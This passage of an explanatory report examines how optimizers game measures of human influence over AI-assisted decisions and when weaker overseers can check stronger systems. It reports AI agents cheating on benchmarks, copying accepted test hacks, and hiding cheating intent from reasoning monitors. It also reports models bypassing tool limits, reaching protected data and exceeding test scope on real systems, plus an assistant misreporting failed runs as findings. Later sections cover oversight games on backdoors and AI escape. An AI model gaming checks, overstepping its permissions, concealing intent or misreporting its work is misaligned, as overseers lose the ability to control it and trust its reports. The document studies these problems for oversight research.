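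The same question arises for a regulator that counts the hours boards spend discussing AI recommendations. Long discussions may give directors more control, or directors who already have control may hold longer discussions. In the second case, requiring a minimum number of hours would mostly make meetings longer. Still, a good indicator can measure a symptom of human influence rather than a cause. Miller and his co-authors show that a rule based on a symptom can encourage improvement if changing the cause and symptom together is easier than faking the symptom alone. For example, counting how often directors give a sound technical argument for overruling an AI system might help if the easiest way to produce such arguments is to appoint directors who understand the subject.

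Gaming can even give the measurer useful information. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) considers a measurer that learns which features matter by observing what happens when people change them. But the measurer has to observe true quality afterwards, at least for some people. A company can see whether the engineers it hired are good, but nobody has a comparable measurement of human influence.

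### What happened in Go

Go shows how much a weaker player can gain by moving second, in the sense of training against an opponent whose strategy is already fixed. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained programs called adversaries to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go system at the time. Their best adversary used less than 14 per cent of KataGo's training compute and won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength. It won by inducing serious blunders, but it lost to amateurs, even though KataGo beats professionals.

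The adversary was less skilled at Go in general than KataGo, but it could query KataGo's network as often as its training required. It could not see the network's weights, and KataGo stayed the same throughout. The adversary was arguably more capable in the sense that counts, since it had more information about its opponent than KataGo had about it, but it gained that information by training against an opponent that was already fixed.

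KataGo's developer then added positions based on the attack to the system's training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, found that the retrained system never lost to the original adversary. After they fine-tuned that adversary against the retrained system, it won 92 per cent of games. The fine-tuning took 8 per cent of the compute spent on the defence.

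The researchers then alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. When the defenders had a modest amount of time to search, whichever side had trained last usually beat all the other side's earlier versions. A new adversary trained against the last defender won 81 per cent of games with less than 5 per cent of the defender's compute. In these games the defender had 512 "visits", a measure of how much it searches before each move, and 64 are enough for superhuman play. A system with a different type of neural network also lost 78 per cent of its games to an adversary adapted to it.

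With eight times as much search (4,096 visits instead of 512), the last defender lost only 4 per cent of its games to the new adversary. Extra capability on the defending side can therefore make up for moving first, although another adversary, trained for longer, still won 42 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. Blocking attacks that did not adapt also took relatively little compute, since finding attacks over the nine rounds took 18 times as much as training against them. The attackers' compute looks small only when compared with the defender's whole training, which includes learning to play Go.

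Tests of language models show a similar advantage for whoever adapts last. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them, though the failure rates originally reported for most were near zero. Self-play, in which attackers and defenders train against each other, has since brought large gains in robustness. OpenAI reports in *GPT-Red* (2026) that, on its hardest test of one kind of manipulation, a model trained on the resulting attacks failed one-sixth as often as the company's best released model from four months earlier. In the accompanying paper, also called *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) nevertheless write that robustness "remains far from solved".

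### Guarantees that hold against any attacker

Certified robustness removes the attacker's advantage of moving second, within limits. It guarantees mathematically that no sufficiently small change to an input can alter a classifier's answer, however capable the attacker is and however well it knows the system.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, obtain such a guarantee from almost any classifier. They add random noise to the input many times, with a normal distribution and standard deviation σ, and record the classifier's answer each time. The smoothed classifier returns the most common answer. If there are two possible answers and the winner gets a share p of the votes, with p above one half, no change to the input smaller than

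R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can change the result. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard normal curve below which a fraction p of the values lie, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared components.

For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28, so R is about 0.64. In an image whose pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker could change one value by up to 0.64, or a hundred values by up to 0.064 each, without affecting the answer. The proof shows that even for the worst classifier that would produce the same votes, a change of size d cannot lower the winner's share below Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). A change of 0.5 leaves the winner with at least 61 per cent of the votes, and the share can fall to one half only when d reaches 0.64.

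The guarantee reduces accuracy and takes a lot of computation. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and his co-authors could certify correct answers for 49 per cent of images against changes of up to 0.5, and for 12 per cent against changes of up to 3. The noise needed to certify against the larger changes also cut ordinary accuracy from 67 to 44 per cent. Nobody can compute the vote shares of a large network exactly, so the certificate relies on sampling and has a small chance of being wrong. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative that takes less computation. Designers limit how much the network's output can change for a given change in its input, so a single run provides a certificate without sampling.

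All these guarantees cover only changes that the designer has specified in advance. Cohen and his co-authors prove that the votes alone cannot guarantee safety beyond R, because some classifier with the same votes would fail there. Even a harmless-looking change can fall outside the specified set. For example, a slight rotation of a photograph alters a great many pixel values, although a person sees the same scene, and Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, note that the usual certificates are unlikely to cover it.

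A certificate also doesn't show that the answer is right. Cullen and his co-authors point out that a classifier that always gives the same answer would receive a certificate for every input. An input that an attacker has already manipulated can receive one too. Brau and colleagues distinguish a stable prediction from a correct one, and add that certifying correctness would require knowing the right answer while the system is in use, which no current method comes close to providing.

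An agency could smooth a rating of human influence in the same way and guarantee that alterations to a firm's records up to some size R would not affect it. If every larger alteration cost more than a better rating was worth, no firm would profit from altering its records, however clever its advisers were. But a firm can also leave its records unchanged and let an AI system decide which options its committee sees. The distance between the old and new records is then zero, so the rating is guaranteed to stay the same even though it has become false.

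### How far the comparison goes

A published indicator with a fixed formula gives firms much the same access that the Go adversaries had. A firm can calculate its score under thousands of possible arrangements before it files anything, and the formula will not change in the meantime. If the score depends partly on an inspector's judgment, the firm cannot calculate it in advance, and may lose a year and some credibility with each attempt.

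The Go results concern the worst case, whereas an indicator usually summarises many firms, most of which are not looking for the most effective deception. One firm's success barely affects a national figure, but its method could spread, as happened in Go. Wang and colleagues found that their adversary could beat other Go systems without further training, and that human experts could learn its strategy and use it themselves. Consultants could similarly spread a successful reporting method among firms. Unlike KataGo, however, a regulator can fine firms, demand more evidence or refuse to accept an arrangement that satisfies the formula, all of which make gaming harder or less profitable.

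Social indicators fare worst on feedback. A loss at Go is easy to detect, so KataGo's developer had examples of failure to train on. When an indicator of human influence fails, its score looks the same as a correct one. An agency could partly make up for this by setting up simulated firms, so that it knows how decisions are really made in them, and paying a team to game a draft indicator there. It could then revise the indicator before publishing it, much as self-play exposes a model to attacks before its release. However, a team weaker than the eventual optimizers might not find the tricks that matter.

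Frequent revision would also help the agency respond after the optimizer has adapted, but each new definition breaks the series. This is a problem for an indicator of gradual disempowerment because, unlike a spam filter, it must show a trend over many years. The agency can repair the break only if it kept records detailed enough to recalculate the earlier years under the new definition.

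## Do today's AI systems game the measures people set for them?

Today's AI systems often game measures, particularly when honest work fails and a shortcut is available. Some evidence suggests that newer systems find more shortcuts, but whether they use them depends heavily on their training and instructions. Nearly all of this evidence concerns gaming that people were deliberately looking for.

### Where a proxy stops helping

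Language models gamed their measures before they could act as agents. Developers train them partly on scores from reward models, which stand in for human judgments. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a language model can be optimized against such a proxy. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so they treated the scores of one large reward model as true quality. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimized a language model against these proxies and tracked how the large reward model scored the outputs.

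The true score rose, peaked and then fell. The simplest form of optimization they studied is best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. The gain in true quality, R, then follows

R = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far selection has moved the answers from the model's usual ones, and d² equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. The constant α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how fast the proxy's errors cancel the improvement. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β).

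Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2. The peak is then at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers:

| Answers to choose from | Distance d | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1 million | 3.58 | 1.02 |
| 200 billion | 5.00 | 0 |

The decline in this example is slow, and choosing from a million answers is still far better than taking the first one. A better proxy also helps: Gao and his co-authors found that β shrinks as the proxy gets larger, and halving β doubles both the distance to the peak and the gain there. They fitted the formula to data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself, gave a similar rise and fall with a slightly different formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward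 Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that this second formula also fits training methods that use no separate reward model.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) link the safe amount of pressure to the amount of human feedback. They used a much larger model as the standard of true quality and up to 300,000 comparisons between answers. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of either d² or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Once d² exceeds that logarithm, more pressure brings no further gain and may do harm. Doubling the pressure a proxy can withstand, measured by d², therefore requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons, for example from a thousand to a million.

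Retraining the proxy during optimization has diminishing returns too. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the optimization into k rounds, with a new proxy for each, adds βd log k to true quality, so going from one round to ten helps as much as going from ten to a hundred. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also reports that the benefit of retraining shrinks with each round.

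Gao and his co-authors warned that their formulas might break down once models could actively manipulate the proxy, which the models of 2022 were too weak to do.

### Agents with a shortcut in reach

Current models work as agents, which can search files, run programs and look for an answer key. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested nine of them on ten kinds of task in *CheatBench*. Nearly every task combines an assignment that calls for honest work, a clue that leads to a shortcut, and an action that counts as cheating. In one example, an agent has to work out from a photograph where the photographer stood, and the image's metadata points to a file with the coordinates. The agent is allowed to notice the pointer, but it cheats if it tries to read the file.

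In another task, a manager assesses the agent's ability to design proteins. After the checker rejected seven of its designs, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 wrote that using a colleague's work would misrepresent its abilities and that it shouldn't look, but its next action was to open the colleague's file.

The overall rates below are averages over all ten kinds of task, and the other columns show three of them:

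| Agent | Overall (%) | Mathematical proof (%) | Protein design (%) | Software repair (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 | 62 | 20 | 0 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39 | 82 | 10 | 50 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 | 92 | 35 | 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47 | 90 | 70 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 70 | 75 | 95 | 53 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 72 | 95 | 90 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 75 | 52 | 95 | 68 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75 | 98 | 100 | 5 |
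| Grok 4.7 | 78 | 98 | 100 | 15 |

In several of these tasks, an honest agent could not succeed. The writing grader accepted only text that matched a rival's, and the drawing contest left every valid entry in sixth place. Such tasks show what an agent does when honest effort keeps failing, so the results don't estimate how often agents cheat in ordinary work. A firm that can't afford to keep people in charge but needs a good participation score would be in much the same position as these agents.

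The rates also depend on details of the set-up, so a single cheating rate for a model means little without a description of the conditions. Adding "Don't cheat!" to the instructions cut GPT-6 Astra's average rate from 47 to 3 per cent, but Gemini 3.8 Flash's only from 75 to 59 per cent. Muse Spark 1.3's rate on nine of the ten kinds of task rose from 42 to 97 per cent when the researchers replaced its developer's software for running the agent with general-purpose software.

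### Whether stronger systems game more

Experiments that vary only the size of the optimizer give mixed results. Gao and co-authors compared language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and were surprised to find that true quality peaked at almost the same distance d. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares three models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The larger ones gave better answers, but undeserved credit from a weak grader grew at a comparable rate for all three. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), by contrast, an 8-billion-parameter model trained against a judge that reasons before scoring reached the highest peak but began to decline near step 130, while a 4-billion-parameter model peaked around step 320.

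Evidence from programming suggests that more capable models game tests less. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large tasks, with visible tests for individual features and hidden tests that combine those features. It counts the gap between the two pass rates as gaming. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, and stronger models had smaller gaps, though never zero. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorized test inputs in a table.

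However, the gap is an imperfect measure of gaming, because an agent that tries honestly but can't make the parts of a program work together also passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones. Some of the improvement in stronger models may therefore come from better programming rather than less gaming. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap also grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the program. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies models that handle images as well as text, also finds that scale reduces gaming without ending it. In its best case, the rate of gaming was still 11.9 per cent at 32 billion parameters.

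CheatBench separates finding a shortcut from taking it. On matched tasks, two earlier models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, found fewer of the planted clues than three current ones, and they also cheated less often after finding one. But the trend toward more cheating isn't uniform. GPT-5 already cheated on 95 per cent of the photograph tasks, and Claude Opus's average cheating rate fell from about 49 per cent in version 5 to about 11 per cent in version 5.5, on the nine kinds of task with figures for both.

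The quality of the measure may matter more than the capability gap. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small language models on school mathematics, rewarding them when an AI judge that did not see the correct answers accepted their solutions. With a 1-billion-parameter judge, the share of the smallest model's answers that were accepted rose from 62 to 100 per cent, while the share that were correct fell from 33 to 2 per cent. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, acceptance rose only from 47 to 58 per cent and accuracy did not change.

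In a comparison Wang planned in advance, the judge with the larger lead over its optimizer was fooled 3.5 times sooner, apparently because it was the worse judge in absolute terms. With only 12 pairings of model and judge, the experiment can't cleanly separate the effect of a judge's quality from the effect of its lead. None of the judges was clearly less capable than the model it judged, so the experiment also provides little evidence about the situation that matters most for indicators of human influence.

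### How one accepted cheat spreads

An optimizer can copy a shortcut instead of discovering one itself. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The agent could report the fault, submit correct code that failed, or break the rules by writing code to fit the faulty test.

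Agents working alone cheated 7 per cent of the time. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94 per cent of agents cheated after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4 per cent of those who had seen only honest work. Even without an example to copy, 30 of 68 agents cheated when Vaid told them that code passing the visible tests is accepted, compared with 4 of 68 who were not told this.

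Catching cheats gave limited protection against further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats. But of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, 59 cheated themselves, probably because a rejected cheat still shows how to pass the test. A regulator that publishes the details of each gaming method it uncovers could have the same problem.

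Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Three rounds after the cheat first appeared, 30 per cent of agents were cheating, compared with 12 per cent when honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test. Of the agents who had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those who had not seen one. This difference largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. In the networks, no agent cheated on the second problem.

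Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. This and its low overall rate in CheatBench are good evidence that a capable model can resist at least some temptations to game a measure. But good behaviour under one measure is weak evidence of good behaviour under another. The same model chose the planted proof in 62 per cent of CheatBench's mathematical tasks. Vaid also cites an experiment by Hu and colleagues (2026) in which an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

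### Workarounds on real systems

Models have also gone around restrictions on real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that a token or a fee should have protected, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in their own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that in one case Claude Haiku 4.5 told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide.

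Anthropic judged that these actions had minimal real-world impact. A false tip to the police is also not gaming in the sense of improving a score. The workarounds are closer to gaming, because the model treated a limit as an obstacle to finishing its task. Firms might treat a rule requiring human participation the same way.

In a more serious case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. Anthropic had switched off the anti-hacking safeguards it builds into generally released models.

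A model that behaves better on average can still cause such incidents. In its April 2026 risk report on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said the model appeared to be the best-aligned it had released but sometimes took concerning actions to work around obstacles to a task. Anthropic also noted that people were letting this model act more autonomously than any before it. Even if a model misbehaves on a smaller share of tasks, it can cause more incidents if it does many more tasks with less supervision.

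More reassuringly, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that a check of recent internal tests found no model had broken out of a properly enclosed test environment, although models had used errors in how staff configured some environments. But apart from the Mythos 5 incident, which the UK AI Security Institute observed and reported first, these findings come from a company that searched its own records and published the results. A developer that searched less would have fewer incidents to report, so a count of disclosed incidents is a poor way to compare developers.

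### Models that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. It could make test results misleading, because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would score well but behave differently in use.

CheatBench does not show this pattern. Phan and colleagues looked for runs in which the agent said it suspected a test of its honesty or a planted shortcut. Agents cheated in 74.6 per cent of those runs and in 62.3 per cent of the others. This does not rule out an effect of suspicion, because an agent usually has to find the bait before it can suspect it, and finding the bait also makes cheating possible. An agent may also recognize a test without writing that down, in which case its run would be counted in the wrong group.

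A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. In four incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during hacking exercises. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. A model that believes its targets are simulated may be less careful with them, so awareness of being tested could make a model behave either better or worse in a test than in ordinary use. Measurers need to know which before they can correct for the effect, and they can't find out by comparing what agents wrote.

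### What caught gaming says about the rest

CheatBench can detect only the shortcuts it is built to watch for. Phan and his co-authors acknowledge that an agent with a low score did not take the planted opportunities but may still cheat in other ways.

Anthropic's search for the hacking incidents shows how easily a measurer can miss even conspicuous cases. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but omitted a set of transcripts that it should have included. Staff came across that set while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluation group, and found a fourth incident in it. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an automated filter flagged, and the search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

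When two reviewers look for gaming, the overlap between their lists can help estimate how many cases both missed, a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose one reviewer finds 40 cases, the other finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second reviewer has found half of the first reviewer's cases. If the second reviewer also found half of all cases, there are about 60 in total. Together the two found 50 different cases, so they missed about 10.

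This estimate assumes that a case one reviewer misses is no harder for the other to find. If some cases are too subtle for both, the true total is higher, and we can't tell from the two lists how much higher. Anthropic's wider search found all four incidents that staff already knew about and no others as serious, which is some evidence that few similar incidents remain in those transcripts. But the first scan and the wider search both relied on AI systems to read the material, so both may have missed the same incidents.

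Researchers can expose some otherwise invisible gaming with a second measure withheld from the optimizer, such as the hidden tests in SpecBench or the large reward model that Gao and his co-authors treated as the truth. The second measure must be better than the proxy, and such a measure is hard to find for human influence. Even in the laboratory, it may be wrong. Gao and his co-authors point out that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people actually want, including cases in which human judges choose answers that only appear good.

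Punishing the gaming that people detect can make the remaining gaming harder to detect. Vaid describes an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which a monitor detected cheating by reading a model's written reasoning. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward, heavily optimized models kept cheating but stopped revealing the intention in their reasoning. Models can also game measures of honesty. Phan and his co-authors report that Anthropic undid a training run in which agents had learned to earn an honesty reward by adding excessive disclaimers. A fall in detected cases can therefore mean less gaming or better concealment, and a detector that developers also use for training is a poor way to tell which.

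## When can a weaker party check the work of a stronger one?

A weaker party can check the work of a stronger one when the work makes a precise claim and testing that claim takes far less effort than producing the work. A child can confirm that a finished sudoku follows the rules, even if no adult in the house could solve it. Such checks are the strongest case against the view that capable optimizers must defeat every measure. Reward models and participation scores fail because an optimizer can raise the proxy without improving the goal. If the measurer can easily test the goal itself, there is no proxy to exploit, however capable the optimizer is.

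### Checking a billion multiplications with a few million

A matrix is a grid of numbers. Multiplying two matrices of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns by the schoolbook method takes 1,000 multiplications for each of a million entries, or a billion in all. Suppose a powerful but untrusted computer reports that A times B equals C. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to test this without repeating the work. The checker draws a list r of 1,000 random zeros and ones and compares

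A(Br) with Cr

One round takes about 3 million multiplications, because the comparison needs three products of a matrix and a list, and each takes a million. The two sides always agree if C is correct and disagree at least half the time if it is wrong. A single wrong entry in C, for example, affects Cr only when r has a 1 in the matching position, which is true of half of all lists. Several errors can cancel each other out, but for at most half of the lists, because whenever they cancel for one list, switching the position that matches a wrong entry from 0 to 1, or from 1 to 0, gives a list for which they don't.

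A wrong answer therefore passes all 20 rounds with a probability of at most 1 in 2²⁰, which is less than one in a million. The 20 rounds take 60 million multiplications, 6 per cent of the original billion.

This guarantee assumes nothing about the computer that produced C, which could be arbitrarily more capable than the checker. But the computer has to commit to C before the checker draws the lists. If it had all 20 lists in advance, it could arrange errors that cancel out on every one. The order of moves also matters in strategic classification, but here the checker moves second.

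### Interactive proofs and proof checkers

In an interactive proof, a weak checker questions a powerful prover and uses randomness to catch false claims. Suppose the prover tells a colour-blind checker that two otherwise identical balls are red and green. The checker holds the balls behind their back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. The prover can always tell if the colours differ, but can only guess if they are the same, with less than a one-in-a-million chance of being right 20 times in a row. Twenty correct answers therefore give the checker good evidence of a difference they cannot see.

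In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on other researchers' work, proved that this method lets a checker with modest computing power verify the answer to any problem that a computer could solve with a modest amount of memory, even if solving it would take an astronomical amount of time. One such problem is determining which player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex.

For mathematical claims, the prover can also write out a complete proof for a simple program to check line by line. In December 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze publicly asked for help checking the proof of an important theorem he had developed with Dustin Clausen, because he was not completely sure it was right. In a project that became known as the Liquid Tensor Experiment, volunteers wrote the proof out for Lean, a widely used proof checker, and finished in 2022. Lean could not have found this proof, but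 to check it, Lean only had to confirm that each step followed from the rules.

A proof checker certifies only the formal statement it is given, so people still have to confirm that the statement means what they intended. Mathematicians can do that for a famous conjecture, but nobody has a formal statement of "people still control this firm".

### Debate between AI systems

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to extend easy checking to questions without formal proofs. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and narrow their disagreement at each step, until a person can settle what remains.

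*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one system writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer says a certain function returns a wrong value. The first system traces the function step by step, and the reviewer objects that one step relies on a library that behaves differently from how the first system describes it. The first system cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the company uses another version of the library. A person can now check the version number without understanding the rest of the program.

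The 2018 proposal included a proof that such debates let a limited judge settle problems far too complex for the judge to solve alone. But the proof assumed that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so an honest debater can always find the flaw in a false argument. When their computing power is limited, a dishonest debater can split a false claim into parts so difficult that neither side can tell which part is wrong. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

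Suppose a dishonest debater says that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is really the product of two large primes. Both debaters can quickly test whether the number has factors, but no known method finds them in a reasonable time. The dishonest debater divides the smaller numbers into ranges and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. The opponent knows that at least one range does but can't tell which, and the dishonest debater divides whichever range the opponent challenges into smaller ones. If an argument has a single flaw and splits into ten parts at every step, an opponent who guesses has a one-in-a-million chance of picking the flawed part six times in a row. Brown-Cohen et al. note that such obfuscated arguments also arose naturally in earlier experiments.

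### Putting a probability on each claim

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose prover-estimator debate, in which the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. A prover splits its argument into subclaims, and an estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks one subclaim and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right. The debate continues on that subclaim, and a human judges the last and smallest one. The prover earns points mainly by showing that an estimate was wrong in the direction it named.

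Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of them false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator says that one is false and gives each a 1 in 10 chance of being false. The prover's argument as a whole fails under this estimate. To score, the prover has to point to a bad estimate, but the subclaim it picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only a tenth. If the prover obfuscates again in the next round, the error shrinks to at most a hundredth.

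Brown-Cohen et al. prove that an honest estimator can limit a dishonest prover's winnings in this way with only somewhat more computation than the prover uses. How much more depends on q, the number of subclaims the prover may make at each step, because the bound contains the factor 2³ᑫ. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the method is practical only when each step has few subclaims.

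The protocol makes an honest prover's task harder, because the estimator can cast doubt on many true subclaims at once. The prover is sure to win only if its argument is stable, which means that if each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong. Here ρ (rho) measures how sensitive the argument is.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a drug that two thirds of published studies find effective. A quarter of those studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that the majority verdict is wrong is at most 20 per cent. If an argument has ten steps that must all hold, ρ is 10, and a 5 per cent chance of error in each step can make the chance of a wrong conclusion as high as 50 per cent.

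The protocol rejects a true claim if there is no stable argument for it. For a regulator, this is the right way to err, because a firm that can't give a stable argument that people control its decisions fails the check. The prover's average payoff also falls below a known threshold when the method isn't working, so developers can detect the failure, whereas they usually can't tell when an indicator has stopped being informative.

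But the reward for honesty can be very small. The guaranteed average payoff is (1/ρ)^(d + 1), where d is the depth of the debate. With ρ at 4 and a depth of 5, this is 1/4,096, although the payoff from a single round can be as high as 1. Training would have to work with this faint signal. An earlier version of the theorem also defined stability incorrectly, and the current one corrects the error.

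Checking a model from outside is not always possible, even in principle. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that there are AI models, perhaps contrived ones, whose harmful behaviour no efficient filter can reliably screen out without access to the model's internals. The proof assumes that certain cryptographic problems are as hard as experts believe.

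### How success falls as the gap grows

The theorems describe the best available strategies, which real overseers may not find. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how well weaker language models oversee stronger ones in four games. They used Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. If the overseer's rating in a game is G and its opponent's is H, the overseer wins with probability

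1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Each model received one rating as overseer and another as opponent, and the researchers fitted lines relating both to the model's general ability. They took general ability from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of AI answers. A general gap of 400 points means that people would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven. At that gap, the fitted lines give these success rates:

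| Game | The overseer's task | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the correct side after three rounds of argument | 51.7 |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer among the players | 13.5 |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden malicious behaviour in a program | 10.0 |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4 |

The rates generally fall further as the gap widens. Debate has a much higher rate than the other games only because a judge who guesses at random is right half the time, and at this gap the judge barely does better than that after hearing the debate.

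The 400-point figures are extrapolations, because the 14 models, all from early 2025 or earlier, spanned only 274 points. The researchers told models to deceive their overseers but didn't train the models to do so, and many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person. The debates were ordinary exchanges of arguments, without the rules and rewards of prover-estimator debate, so they don't test that proposal.

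How success changes with capability is more informative than the exact percentages. In Debate, more capable models were better judges but won no more often as debaters. This agrees with Wang (2026), which found that a judge's own quality may matter more than its lead over the model it judges. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped the attacker more than the overseer because stronger models more often produced backdoors that worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to detect than those of weaker models.

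Engels and colleagues also study a chain of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every link has to hold, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose the final system is 400 points stronger than the first overseer, and a point of general ability is worth a point in the game for either role:

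| Steps in the chain | Success if the game favours neither role (%) | Success if it favours overseers by 400 points (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 50 |
| 2 | 6 | 58 |
| 3 | 3 | 56 |

A chain of AI systems, each overseeing a stronger one, helps only if overseeing is easier than evading when both sides are equally capable. Even then, too many links make the chain more likely to fail. An agency that plans to use AI systems to watch stronger ones should therefore first find out whether the task favours the overseer or the evader.

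The risk of failure also grows with repetition. If each round of oversight has a 1 per cent chance of failing and a single failure is permanent, failure is more likely than not after 69 rounds. With a 10 per cent chance, it takes only seven rounds.

### AI as the measurer's assistant

People measuring human influence can narrow the capability gap by using an AI assistant, but then they have to trust its judgment. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees.

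An assistant may also favour its own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight AI judges ranked medical answers from eight models. Each judge favoured its own model's answers, placing them on average 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did, even when those answers were among the weakest. An assistant that similarly favoured AI work over human work would be particularly unsuitable for measuring human influence, which often involves comparing the two. It could undervalue the work of a committee's human members and raise a false alarm, or overrate a firm's AI-written account of how much those members decide.

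*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) reports that some strong models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, mark their own answers down. It also found no significant correlation between the quality of a model's answers and its bias, so choosing the most capable assistant does not ensure a fair one. An agency would have to test each candidate on cases whose quality it already knows.

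Having a different model review the work may not be enough either. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, found signs that models built on Qwen, a Chinese model family, favour each other's output.

Assistants also misreport their own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of Epoch's tests in which GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22 per cent of runs could not return an answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", found that agents asked to discover a new training technique achieved at most 15 per cent of the gains from a human-designed one.

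These faults matter much less if the measurer asks the assistant for easily checked evidence instead of a verdict. An assistant that searches a million records and points to two that contradict each other saves the measurer from searching them all, and a person can compare the two directly. If it finds nothing, the measurer learns little unless they know how often it misses contradictions.

### Which claims about human influence can be checked?

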